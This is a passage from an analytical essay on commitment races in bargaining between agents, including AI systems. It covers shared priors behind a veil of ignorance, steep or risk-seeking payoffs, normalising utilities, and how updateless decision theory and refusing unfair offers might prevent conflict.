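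A deal could include an expiry date or a clause that voids it if a trusted AI system later judges that the terms were poorly thought out. However, an expiry date gives both countries a reason to race for a better position before the deal ends, because the new terms will favor whichever country is ahead at that point.

For private deals, Forethought suggests limiting the share of future resources that anyone can commit, to perhaps 10%. A similar limit would preserve most of the benefit of a deal between the two countries. If the winner handed over only a tenth of its 10,000 units, each country, with even odds of winning, would value its prospects as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 without a deal. The winner would also have less reason to break its word, since it would give up 1,000 units instead of 5,000. The 3,000 figure depends on logarithmic utility, under which the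 first few units matter far more than the rest.

### Which veil should agents share?

Unlike the two countries in Forethought's example, which don't know who will win, Ngo's agents may already know who they are, and have to work out what they would have chosen if they didn't. A reader who replied to Ngo objected that there may be several natural ways to do this. Suppose that most minds regard five different priors as natural. Everyone would avoid disastrous conflict if they all adopted the same prior, but some priors would slightly favour A and others B. A could therefore restart the race, this time over which prior to share, by committing early to using only the one that suits it best and expecting the others to go along.

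Reasonable priors could disagree. For example, A might run as a single AI system, while B runs as three identical copies that all care about B's total share. One veil gives an agent an even chance of being A or B. Another gives it an equal chance of being any of the four systems, so its chance of being A is one quarter. If utility is logarithmic, the best policy gives A a share equal to the chance of being A, which is half the pie under the first veil and a quarter under the second. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. The two agents in *The Commitment Races problem* that fought over what counts as bullying had a similar disagreement.

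Another reader did not see how Proposal 5 answered the objection that an agent behind the veil has no obvious prior. Ngo seems to reply that agents can choose a useful prior and don't have to discover a correct one. But to know which prior would be most useful for cooperation, an agent needs some idea of what other agents exist and how they reason. Forming that idea already requires a prior, unless one candidate stands out so clearly that almost any agent would pick it.

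The regress matters less if the candidate priors are close together. For example, the two equals from earlier, who can each expect 30 from a fight over a pie of 100, might be considering two priors. One would give A 50 + *g* and B the rest, and the other would do the reverse. If neither party insists on its favourite, they split the pie equally. If both insist, they fight. This is a game of Chicken, and when both randomise, each insists with probability *g*/20.

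| Gain from one's favourite prior (*g*) | Chance that each insists | Chance of a fight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 75% | 56% |
| 5 | 25% | 6% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% |

The chance of a fight is proportional to the square of the gain, so reducing the disagreement to a third makes a fight a ninth as likely. The prisoner's dilemma that Ellingsen and Miettinen found is also less of a threat here, because a party loses much less by yielding. When *g* is 5, a party that yields still gets 45, compared with 30 from a fight. A party whose opponent is trying to commit gains by trying too only if attempts succeed less than a quarter of the time.

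Agents could also narrow the disagreement by averaging. Suppose A would get 50 under one prior and 25 under another. A might propose an average that puts two thirds of the weight on the first prior, and B one that puts two thirds on the second. A would then get about 42 under its own proposal and about 33 under B's. Averaging those two proposals in the same way would shrink the gap from about 8 to about 3. Repeating this would never close the gap completely, but the gap would soon be too small to fight over. Either agent could still stop at any stage and commit to its latest proposal.

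The more serious difficulty is limiting the list of candidate priors, since A could invent one that gives it 69 and commit to it. B would get 31 by accepting and 30 by fighting, so if B cares only about the consequences, it accepts, however contrived the prior. Ngo's condition that the prior must clearly not be cherry-picked works only if agents are willing to reject cherry-picked priors even when they would do better by accepting. A shared prior would do little to protect agents that always yield to a credible commitment, because whoever committed first could choose the prior.

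The point at which agents settle on a prior also matters. For example, if two developers agreed on a prior before either knew whose system would be stronger, neither would know which prior to push for. But when an agent that already knows it is A asks what it would have chosen behind the veil, it can gain by imagining the veil in a way that suits it. The regress is therefore a greater threat to agents that reconstruct a veil afterwards than to parties that agree while they are actually ignorant.

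None of this makes the regress fatal. The reader who raised it thought that agents were somewhat less likely to have a prior that told them to insist on their favourite than a more ordinary one, and that a veil of ignorance might still mostly solve the problem in the actual world. He concluded that commitment races have no general solution on paper, so the answer depends on which agents exist and what priors they have. He also objected that, even if every agent used the same prior, some powerful agents might value a very large share so highly that allowing hawkish commitments would look like a good bet from behind the veil.

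## What changes when the payoff from hawkishness rises steeply?

The reader who warned of a race over priors also raised an objection he considered less trivial. He argued that if some powerful agents have unusual enough utilities, permitting hawkish commitments is a good bet even from behind the veil. His example is an agent whose utility is exponential in the number of paperclips.

Suppose each extra paperclip doubles an agent's utility. The agent would give up a certain 1,000 paperclips for any better-than-even chance of 1,001, even if it got nothing when it lost. It would also give them up for a chance of about 1 in 10^301 of getting 2,000. This agent has steep payoffs, meaning that its utility rises more than proportionally with the share it wins. Steep payoffs increase what strong agents gain from a hawkish policy, relative to what weak agents lose.

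### Agents that know what they want

Suppose two agents have the same steep payoffs and know it, but don't know which will be stronger. They can again choose between a hawkish policy, which gives the strong party 90% of the pie, and an even split. If utility is the square of the share, the hawkish policy gives an average utility of (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and the even split gives 0.25. If a fight leaves both with nothing, they prefer the hawkish policy unless more than 39% of meetings end in a fight.

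| Utility of a share *x* | Average from a 90:10 split | Even split | Fight rate at which the two policies tie | Chance of being strong at which they tie, without fights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
| *x*² | 0.41 | 0.25 | 39% | 30% |
| *x*³ | 0.365 | 0.125 | 66% | 17% |
| exp(10*x*) − 1 | 4,052 | 147 | 96% | 2% |

In the last row, once an agent's share is large, each additional tenth of the pie multiplies its utility by about 2.7. Such an agent would accept a fight in nineteen out of twenty meetings for what it would gain in the twentieth.

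Steep payoffs can also remove a disagreement, as the last column shows. With square-root utility, a party with a 38% chance of being the stronger one and a party with a 62% chance could not agree on a policy. With squared utility, both want the hawkish policy.

But agents can want unequal divisions without wanting fights. The agents in the last row would do even better under a rule that the weaker party always yields and the stronger takes everything, as long as both could see which of them was weaker. They would keep the gamble but avoid fights, which only waste what they are gambling for.

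Fights become harder to avoid if the parties can only agree on a fixed division. In the earlier example of two equals who could fight over a pie of 100, with 60 left for the winner, both preferred any share between 30 and 70 to a fight. With squared utility, each values the fight as much as a guaranteed 42, so the range shrinks to between 42 and 58. At exponents above about 3.8, no fixed division is acceptable to both. The same is true with the exponential utility in the table, where each party would want at least 53.

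Powell's remedy of drawing lots works especially well here. A coin toss for the whole pie is worth about 55 times as much to the exponential agents as a fight in which the winner gets only 60. They would still need some way to make the loser of the toss hand over the pie. Agents that can bind themselves to demands can probably bind themselves to a coin toss too, provided they do it before either has committed to something else.

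### An agent that commits alone

Steep payoffs do more harm when each agent decides for itself. In the earlier example, A and B could each lock in a demand for 70 before learning which of them was stronger, or wait and split the pie 60:40. A fight left the stronger with 45 and the weaker with 10. When utility was proportional to the share received, both did better by waiting.

Now suppose that each party's utility is the cube of its share, and that everything else stays the same.

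| | B waits | B locks in 70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 140,000 | 59,063 |
| A locks in 70 | 172,000 | 46,063 |

*A's average utility when utility is the cube of the share.*

If B waits, A now does better by locking in its demand, because getting 70 half the time outweighs getting only 10 the other half. If B has locked in, A still does better by waiting. Both parties would have waited before, but the game has now become Chicken. If each randomises, each locks in 71% of the time. Fights also happen 71% of the time, because a strong party resists the other's demand even if it waited.

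The switch occurs at an exponent between 2.1 and 2.2, so the payoffs must be fairly steep for a demand of 70 to beat waiting. They can be less steep if the party demands more. A demand of 89, about the most a weak opponent would concede, beats waiting once the exponent reaches about 1.03.

With proportional utility, a lone agent that does not know its strength does best by demanding a safe 54. If the utility exponent is above about 1.3, it prefers to gamble on demanding 89, so even mildly steep payoffs remove its reason to make the lower demand.

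A party that faces an extreme demand also gains little by holding back. If B has locked in 89, A gets 11 by yielding when it is weak and 10 by fighting. With squared utility, two parties that randomise between waiting and demanding 89 would each make the demand about 99% of the time.

These agents would not choose to lock in 70 regardless of strength as a shared policy, because they would always fight. With cubed utility, each would then average 46,063, compared with 140,000 from waiting. They would prefer to demand 70 only if strong, which gives each an average of 185,000 without any fights. With proportional utility, any error in identifying the stronger party made this policy worse than waiting. With cubed utility, it remains better as long as such errors cause fights less than about 32% of the time.

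So when the payoff from hawkishness rises steeply, agents who don't yet know how powerful they will be have reason to accept hawkish demands by the strong, even though some fights will result. But this doesn't justify a race in which everyone makes such demands before learning who is strong.

### Do risk-seekers fight harder?

Economists call an agent with steep payoffs risk-seeking, meaning that it prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average. *Conflict and attitudes toward risk* (Skaperdas, 1991) studied how risk attitudes affect conflict between two agents who share the same attitude. *Risk, production and conflict when utilities are as if certain* (Hausken, 2010) extended the analysis to many agents of two kinds, which can differ in their attitudes to risk and in how efficiently they produce and fight. The fraction of agents that are risk-seeking is part of the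 result in Hausken's model.

An agent that likes gambling does not necessarily put more into a fight or win more often. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) studied contests in which both parties spend money or effort to improve their odds. They found that the more timid party always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where the contestants' possible losses are capped. Without a cap, the result varies. If the contestants divide the prize according to effort instead of competing for all of it, their attitudes to risk make no difference.

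The first result is easiest to explain when the loser gets nothing, however much it has spent. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending, and the winner keeps the prize minus its own spending. If the first has square-root utility and the second has squared utility, the first spends about 42 and the second about 24, so the first, more timid contestant wins 64% of the time. Each unit a contestant spends reduces what it keeps if it wins, and the contestant with squared utility values those last units most, so it is less willing to spend them.

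Steep payoffs can therefore make an agent eager to gamble without making it a strong opponent. This limits the objection to Ngo, because that objection concerns agents that are both powerful and unusual. If an agent's strength depends partly on how much it sacrifices to prepare for a fight, the agents with the steepest payoffs may not be the strongest.

### Agents that do not know what they want

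Ngo's veil hides values as well as strength, so an agent behind it must compare a policy's effects across different sets of values. Suppose a hawkish policy raises a strong agent's utility by 10 and lowers a weak agent's by 4. At even odds of being either agent, the policy looks good, with an average gain of 3. But the scale of the strong agent's utility is arbitrary. Multiplying it by 0.3 would not change any of that agent's choices, yet its gain would fall to 3 and the average would become a loss of 0.5.

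This difficulty did not arise for agents that knew their values, because each compared its own gains and losses on a single scale. An agent's choices between gambles show how large one of its gains is relative to its other gains, but not relative to another agent's gains.

Harsanyi approached the problem in two ways, both based on the theory of rational choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s (Mongin and Pivato, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, 2018). In 1953, he briefly sketched what later writers called the Impartial Observer Theorem, his result about choice behind a complete veil. In it, an observer ranks social arrangements as if the observer had an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their position.

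To find the arrangement with the highest average utility, the observer must know whether they would rather be a weak agent that likes staples or a strong agent that likes paperclips. The theorem relies on such comparisons, so we can't use it to make them.

The second approach does not use the imaginary observer. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived a measure of social welfare that is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The weights are difficult to set because multiplying an agent's utility by 0.3 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 0.3. Harsanyi argued that whether the weights are objective or rest on personal value judgements depends on how much factual information about the individuals is available.

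The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the sum measures welfare, because the utilities in it are only a convenient way of describing preferences between gambles. An agent may have exponential utility because its thousandth paperclip does it vastly more good than its first, or just because it likes long odds, and it would behave the same way in either case. If it just likes long odds, the objection to Ngo is much weaker, because the huge utilities reflect only a taste for gambling, which is no reason for anyone else to defer to it.

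Karni and Weymark (2023) describe one reply to this critique: the observer's own choices reveal how they compare one person's utility with another's. The philosopher John Broome similarly argues that people arrive at these comparisons when they judge whose benefit should count for more. Both ideas work for an observer who already has moral opinions. An agent behind Ngo's veil has set aside all its values, so it has no such choices or judgements to consult, and these replies don't settle which unit it should use to compare utilities.

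### Putting utilities on a common scale

An agent could avoid this problem by adopting a rule for scaling everyone's utility. One such rule, normalising by range, sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of utilities on this scale. Karni and Weymark derive equal weights for everyone from axioms about a single set of individual preferences, whereas earlier work had claimed that deriving equal weights required comparing many possible societies.

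Another rule normalises by variance. It stretches or shrinks each agent's utility until its spread across the possible outcomes is the same for everyone.

Suppose that a strong agent, whose utility from a share *x* of the pie is exp(10*x*) − 1, faces a weak agent whose utility equals its share. Under the hawkish policy, the strong agent gets 90% of the pie and the weak agent gets 10%, instead of half each. For the variance rule, assume that every share from nothing to the whole pie is equally likely.

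| Scale | Strong agent's gain | Weak agent's loss | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 7,955 | 0.40 | Hawkish |
| Same range | 0.36 | 0.40 | Restrained |
| Same variance | 1.81 | 1.39 | Hawkish |

On the range scale, the strong agent gets only 0.37 from 90% of the pie, because it places most of the value on the last tenth. The steepness that was supposed to make its claim overwhelming therefore weakens it. If the hawkish policy gave the strong agent the whole pie, it would gain 0.99 while the weak agent would lose 0.50, and the verdict would change.

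The verdict also depends on which agent is strong. If the exponential agent is the weak one, it loses less than 0.01 on the range scale when its share falls from 50% to 10%, because it gets little value from a moderate share, while its opponent gains 0.40. An agent behind the veil that thought it was equally likely to be either one, and equally likely to be strong or weak, would therefore choose the hawkish policy after all.

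Both rules also require agents to decide which outcomes are possible. Suppose the exponential agent could have won ten such pies. Its utility from winning one is then a negligible fraction of its range, while its opponent, whose utility is proportional to the amount of pie it wins, still gets a tenth of its range from each pie. If there is no limit to how many paperclips might exist, the agent has no best outcome to set at 1, so normalising by range is impossible.

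The variance rule does not limit how much one outcome can count. Suppose an agent cares only about one outcome, which has a probability of one in a million. Its utility for that outcome would be about 1,000 on the variance scale, whereas the range for the agent with proportional utility is about 3.5. But the outcome adds only about 0.001 to a policy's expected utility unless the policy makes it more likely.

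Agents behind the veil have no basis for choosing a rule, and each rule suits some values better than others. An agent that already knows its values could therefore try to commit early to the scale that favours them, just as it could with a prior.

### Is a hawkish outcome simply the best one?

Ngo did not see the objection as a problem for his proposal. He replied that if the gains to powerful agents outweigh the losses to weak ones, the hawkish outcome just seems optimal.

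His critic answered that it would not be optimal by the critic's own values. The critic cares about happy people, and his utility rises at most in proportion to their number. He did not accept that the best use of his resources was to turn them all into paperclips because another agent's utility rose exponentially with the number of paperclips. He allowed that a preference utilitarian, who thinks satisfying preferences is good in proportion to their strength, might accept that conclusion.

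Ngo's reply is a reasonable defence of the veil as a cure for conflict. If every agent follows the shared policy, the weak yield and the strong get their large shares, so there is no race, though the result is very unequal. But "optimal" here means the highest sum of utilities on some common scale. People who don't weigh all preferences by their strength have no reason to accept that standard, and even those who do must still choose a scale, which can decide the answer, as in the last example.

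If applied consistently, the standard also has little to do with power. On the scale in the first row of the table above, raising the exponential agent's share of the pie from 10% to 90% gains it about 8,100, while the other agent loses 0.8. Under the veil, the exponential agent should therefore get the larger share even when it is the weaker party. A strong agent with ordinary values would have to give almost everything to a weak one that wanted it badly enough, which goes much further than allowing strong agents to make tough demands. The critic rejected this conclusion when he declined to turn his own resources into paperclips.

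A policy of giving more to agents with steeper payoffs would also encourage dishonesty, because every agent would have a reason to claim that its payoffs were steep. A fight reveals which agent is stronger, but two agents could disagree indefinitely about which of them wanted something more.

In his later work, Harsanyi corrected preferences for factual errors and excluded antisocial ones such as malice. Neither step would obviously rule out the exponential agent's preferences, since the agent bears no malice and may have no false beliefs about paperclips.

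### How common would such agents have to be?

The critic's argument depends on there being agents that gain an enormous amount from being hawkish and are not correspondingly rare. He thought some such agents probably exist, but did not estimate how many.

The number required depends heavily on the common utility scale. Suppose most agents have proportional utility, *x*, and a few have utility exp(10*x*) − 1, where *x* is the agent's share. Each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak in any meeting. The hawkish policy again gives the strong party 90%, but one meeting in ten ends in a fight that leaves both with nothing. Compared with an even split, an agent with proportional utility then loses 0.05 units of utility on average, and an agent with exponential utility gains about 3,500.

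| Scale | Share of exponential agents at which the policies tie |
| --- | --- |
| As written | 1 in 70,000 |
| Same variance | 18% |
| Same range | 24% |

If agents take the utilities as written, one exponential agent in 70,000 is enough to make the hawkish policy the better choice. If agents adjust them for range or variance, nearly a fifth or a quarter of the population must be exponential.

Steeper payoffs don't necessarily strengthen the argument. If the unusual agents' utility is exp(100*x*) − 1, a 90% share is worth almost nothing to them on the range scale, and they would have to make up more than 99.9% of the population to justify the same policy. If the strong party took the whole pie instead of 90%, they would need to make up only about 10%. Under range normalisation, rare agents can't dominate the choice of policy merely because their utilities are numerically large.

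Without normalisation, the expected value of a hawkish policy depends on how quickly the prior probability of an agent falls as its payoffs become steeper. If agents have utility exp(*kx*), where *x* is the agent's share and a higher *k* means steeper payoffs, each increase of 1 in *k* makes a 90% share worth about 2.5 times as much. If agents also become half as likely with each increase, those with steeper payoffs still contribute more to this expected value, and the steepest dominate it. If they become a third as likely, those with steeper payoffs contribute less.

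A common way to assign priors is to make simpler descriptions more likely. This makes it hard for the probabilities to fall fast enough. "Exponential with *k* equal to ten to the power of a billion" is hardly longer than "exponential with *k* equal to ten", so the first agent would not be vastly less likely than the second under such a prior. This supports the critic if the prior really is about descriptions.

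A prior about agents that survive long enough to become powerful might look different. An agent that repeatedly bets everything it has at even odds has about a one in a million chance of surviving twenty bets. If it survives, it has about a million times its original resources, so surviving gamblers may be both very rare and very powerful. Selection would then reduce how often other agents meet them, but not how dangerous those meetings are.

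Unusual utilities can also favour restraint. Suppose a second unusual agent is desperate not to lose, with a utility of −exp(10(1 − *x*)). It loses about 7,955 if its share falls from 50% to 10%, as much as the exponential agent gains if its share rises from 50% to 90%. If the two are equally common, and equally likely to be strong or weak, the exponential agent's expected gain from the hawkish policy equals the desperate agent's expected loss. Any risk of a fight then favours restraint, because the desperate agent would lose the most if it ended up with nothing.

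This defence works only if the two kinds of agent are almost exactly balanced. If 50.5% of the population were exponential and 49.5% desperate, the hawkish policy would produce an average gain of about 39 if there were no fights. An agent with proportional utility would gain or lose only 0.4. The critic seems to have considered only agents that gain from hawkishness, and gave no reason to expect them to outnumber their opposites. But nobody has given a reason to expect an exact balance either.

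### Tiny probabilities of vast utility

The critic noted that his argument resembles Pascal's Wager, in which any chance of an infinite reward in heaven, however small, outweighs every earthly consideration. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, examined a version with finite rewards and concluded that every view on how to handle it is controversial.

*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* attributes the problem to the combination of giving some probability to every possibility the evidence doesn't rule out, having utility with no upper limit, and maximising expected utility. The most outlandish possibilities usually dominate the decisions of an agent that does all three. An agent that considers every conceivable set of values behind the veil faces a similar problem, because it can always imagine another agent with even steeper payoffs.

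Dropping any one of these features would help, but at a price:

- An agent could ignore any possibility below some minimum probability. It would then disregard exponential agents if they were rare enough, but the cutoff would be arbitrary, and agents with different cutoffs might choose different policies.
- It could put a limit on utility. This is the solution that Kokotajlo prefers, although he says that it conflicts with many people's moral intuitions.
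- It could change how it combines probabilities and utilities, for example by giving unlikely outcomes less weight. The penalty would have to be extreme to keep up with utilities that grow so fast.

The second solution is less useful behind a veil than in ordinary decisions. An agent can bound its own utility, but *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* acknowledges that other agents may really have unbounded utilities, and that rationality is usually thought to concern how agents pursue their ends rather than which ends they have. An agent that doesn't know what it will value has to allow for the possibility that its own utility will be unbounded.

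A limit on utility also has to be low enough to affect the bargaining. An agent that stops caring after 10^100 paperclips still behaves like an exponential agent when it bargains over 100 of them. An agent whose utility levelled off at half the pie would gain nothing by demanding more than half, and steep payoffs below that point would make it especially determined to get an even split.

All the alternatives have strange implications. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a minuscule chance of a big enough gain. A timid theory permits an agent to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, an agent can rank one prospect above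 a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third.

A reckless agent behind the veil would have to take the critic's exponential agents seriously, however rare they were, unless it normalised their utilities or expected their opposites to balance them out. A timid agent could ignore them if they were rare enough, and would then rule out hawkish commitments if ordinary agents preferred restraint. But two timid agents with the same prior might still adopt different policies if they disagreed about how rare is rare enough.

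## Do updateless or more capable agents escape commitment races?

A policy that agents choose behind a veil of ignorance restrains them only if they keep to it once they know who they are. An updateless agent would, because it keeps following the policy that was best according to its prior. Some writers on decision theory therefore expect updateless agents, or sufficiently intelligent ones, to avoid commitment races. Others think updatelessness could just as easily start them.

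### The counterfactual mugging

The standard illustration of updatelessness is a thought experiment called the counterfactual mugging. A stranger who is good at predicting behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks an agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

If the coin lands heads, paying only costs the agent $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Most agents would have committed to paying if they had been given the chance before the toss, but would refuse without that chance. An updateless agent pays whether or not it had that chance, because it still judges its policy by its expected value before the toss.

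The stranger's predictions don't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability *r*, a policy of paying is worth 500*r* − 50 and a policy of refusing is worth 500(1 − *r*), so paying is better when *r* is above 55%.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a more formal account. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must choose a rule for deciding instead of a single decision, and it must compare rules without conditioning on its observations. The rule can still prescribe different actions in different circumstances.

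*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls the result "costless commitment". In its example, a driver will rescue an agent stranded in the desert only if he expects it to pay him when they reach town. An agent that would refuse to pay once it was safe needs some way to bind itself, but one that would pay anyway does not, provided the driver can predict this. Schelling's house buyer, by contrast, needed an enforceable bet with a third party.

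An agent that can commit without a commitment device can also make hawkish commitments without one. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo compares going updateless to making many commitments at once. An agent that becomes updateless on a particular day settles how it will act in every situation it ever meets, using the beliefs it held that day. If it believed that most opponents give in to threats, it will keep making threats even after it learns otherwise. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

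### Being early by thinking less

The stranger could replace the coin with a calculation, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that hasn't worked this out gives it even odds, so its prior still favours paying. But the agent could have calculated the digit from the start, whereas no amount of thought would have told it how a coin would land.

Commitment races depend largely on this second kind of ignorance. If two programs can read each other's code, they may have nothing left to observe about each other. Each program's demand follows from its code, but the other program still has to work out what that demand is. If one program fixes its demand after very little thought, the other discovers that demand while still deliberating about its own. An agent can therefore be "early" without acting first in time. Agents that instantly saw every consequence of what they knew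 could not be early in this way.

An updateless agent might conclude that it should think as little as possible. Martín Soto imagines a player of Chicken who has only vague ideas about its opponent. The player realises that further thought might reveal an aggressive opponent and tempt it to yield, so it commits to aggression at once. This may be the best choice judged by the player's own prior. If the opponent reasons the same way, they crash. Abram Demski has described two such agents as competing to make the least informed decision.

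### Refusing unfair offers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a related theory called timeless decision theory, rejects this picture. In his view, an updateless agent never needs to avoid information. It responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted, so a discovery can't harm it unless somebody accepts a loss to punish it for knowing. He also doubts that highly intelligent agents who understood each other would race to issue the first ultimatum, especially if the one that had thought less would win.

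His alternative is to refuse unfair offers often enough that a proposer expects to gain less from them than from a fair offer. Suppose a proposer suggests how to divide 10 units, and both agents get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder thinks 5 each is fair, but the proposer offers 3 and demands 7. If the responder accepts with probability *a*, the proposer gets 7*a* on average, which is less than 5 if *a* is below 5/7, or about 71%. If the responder accepts 70% of the time, the proposer averages 4.9, so a proposer that knows this does better by offering 5.

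| Proposer's demand | Acceptance rate at which it averages 5 | Responder's average | Chance of breakdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 0% |
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 17% |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 29% |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 44% |

*To make an unfair demand unprofitable, the responder must accept slightly less often than this.*

This policy is much gentler than refusing every unfair offer, which matters when the parties honestly disagree about what is fair. In the earlier clash between two fairness standards, B claimed 62.5 out of 100, while A thought 50 was fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, A would accept just under 80% of the time, so they would fail to reach a deal about one time in five, instead of going to war for certain.

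The responder has to refuse more often if the proposer would still get something from a fight. Suppose each side expects 3 units from a fight, and the responder accepts a demand for 6 with probability *a*. The proposer then gets 3 + 3*a* on average, so the responder must accept less than two thirds of the time.

A responder that refuses an offer of 3 gets nothing instead of 3. An agent that cared only about the consequences from that point on would accept, and proposers would exploit it. An updateless agent can refuse because the policy of refusing looked better before the offer arrived.

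The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar remedy in 1984. If everyone could see everyone else's dispositions, a person who always carried out threats could enslave anyone who gave in to them. The victim could escape by becoming someone who always ignores threats. In Parfit's story, this works until the threatener, who has a bomb, forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it in that case. An updateless agent makes no such distinction, and accepts a small risk of disaster as part of a good policy.

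Kokotajlo agrees that agents who reason as Yudkowsky does would probably handle commitment races safely. He worries that developers might build consequentialist AI systems instead, since standard accounts of rationality recommend the best response to whatever others have done. An AI might also learn to reason this way early on and be caught in a race before it could change.

### When the other side does not adapt

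Refusing unfair offers deters only proposers who take the responder's policy into account. Suppose two players are splitting 10, and the proposer can demand only 5 or 7. Some proposers adapt to the responder's policy, and the rest always demand 7. A responder that accepts 70% of unfair offers gets 5 from proposers that adapt and an average of 2.1 from the rest. A responder that always accepts gets 3 from everyone. Refusing 30% of unfair offers is better only if more than about 31% of proposers adapt.

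Suppose a proposer must fix its demand before it learns how the responder behaves. If it demands 7, it gets 7 from a responder that always yields and an average of 4.9 from one that accepts 70% of the time. Demanding 7 is better than demanding 5 if the proposer thinks more than about 5% of responders always yield. Responders could deter unfair demands more strongly by accepting only half of them, since the proposer would then need to expect more than 43% of responders to always yield. But these responders would get an average of only 1.5 from proposers that demanded 7 anyway.

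DiGiovanni makes the general objection in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but sees no strong reason to think that AIs will come to bargain in similar enough ways to make compatible demands. Making fair demands and refusing unfair ones works if everyone does it, or if everyone else adapts to those who do. DiGiovanni asks why an agent that refuses to adapt to others should be confident that they will adapt to it. They may have committed to large demands because they also expected others to adapt.

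Agents also can't always escape a commitment race by promising to cooperate if the other does. This works in a prisoner's dilemma, where both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. But agents dividing a pie may want different divisions even if they agree that fighting is wasteful. Fighting is bad for both in hindsight, but DiGiovanni points out that an agent with extreme preferences or unusual beliefs may have thought beforehand that the risk was worth taking.

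He thinks updatelessness prevents some foolish commitments. An agent that overlooked a reasonable standard of fairness can ask what it would have committed to if it had thought of that standard. But the agent still has a reason not to let its demand depend on the other party's. If neither agent's demand depends on the other's, they are again playing Chicken simultaneously. In the first table, driving straight was the better choice when the other driver was less than 50% likely to do so. If A's prior gives B a 30% chance of driving straight, and B's prior gives A a 40% chance, both drive straight and crash, even though each chose correctly given its own prior.

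*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* supports part of this. In games where an agent faces its twin and each makes a single decision without observing anything, updatelessness doesn't change what they choose, because they have no observations to set aside.

### Which information should an agent act on?

Soto made a broader argument in February 2024. When Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, Soto agreed that they can learn whatever they like, but said they must still decide which information to let their actions depend on. A driver in Chicken who swerves only if they see that the other won't never crashes, but an opponent who knows this will always drive straight. A driver who drives straight whatever the other does can't be exploited in this way, but crashes if the other does the same.

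Soto argues that an agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice would itself depend on everything it had learned, including the other side's commitments. If the agent ignored what it had learned when choosing, it would be relying on its prior again. It could avoid this problem if it knew in advance exactly where each fact would help or hurt. For example, an agent that expected a quiz question about the trillionth digit of pi could resolve to use the answer in the quiz and ignore it when dealing with the mugger. But agents rarely know so precisely what they will face.

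Soto concludes that no rule independent of an agent's prior can settle how much its actions should depend on what it learns. Agents with different priors may therefore choose different rules and end up in conflict, a problem similar to the regress over priors that threatened Ngo's proposals.

He finds the same difficulty in the policy of refusing unfair offers. A proposer that thinks it deserves 7 could punish responders according to how far their idea of fairness differs from its own. The responder wants to make unfair demands unprofitable, the proposer wants to make the responder's standard unprofitable, and each hopes the other will adapt.

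Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents would not reward attempts to be one step more sophisticated than they are. He would refuse offers from any opponent that insisted on playing that way, however sophisticated it became. Soto accepted that a superintelligence could adopt this policy but asked why most would. An AI that expected others to simulate it and adapt would have a reason to be stubborn instead. Yudkowsky's answer explains why agents that share his attitude would do well together, but it gives less reason to think that agents starting from very different priors would all adopt that attitude before committing to something else.

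### Possibilities that an agent had not considered

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that was missing from its prior.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first but foresees how she will respond. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that she will drive straight whatever it does, but a "crazy" one always drives straight. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

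If the predictor is crazy with probability *p*, always driving straight gives Alice an average payoff of −10*p*. Swerving whenever the predictor drives straight gives her −1, because a normal predictor will foresee this and drive straight. She should therefore adopt the second policy if *p* is above one in ten.

But suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to drive straight whatever happens, then sees the predictor driving straight and realises that it may be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors if she had thought of them at the start. If her answer is one half, she swerves.

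But a normal predictor can exploit this by driving straight to make Alice think of crazy predictors. She swerves and gets −1, whereas she would have got 0 if the predictor had known that she would never reconsider. Macé and colleagues also describe a version of updatelessness in which the agent refuses to revise her policy when doing so would let others exploit her in this way. But with a prior of one half, refusing to swerve gives Alice an average of −5 by her revised beliefs, compared with −1 for swerving. They show that in general no policy can both be best by the revised prior and prevent such exploitation, and they prefer the version that others can sometimes exploit.

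Kokotajlo doubted that this solves commitment races, since a bully can threaten an open-minded agent, wait for the threat to expand its awareness, and expect it to give in. A defender of the proposal replied that others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider from the beginning. That gives the agent a good reason to endorse its own decision, but it does little to discourage the bully.

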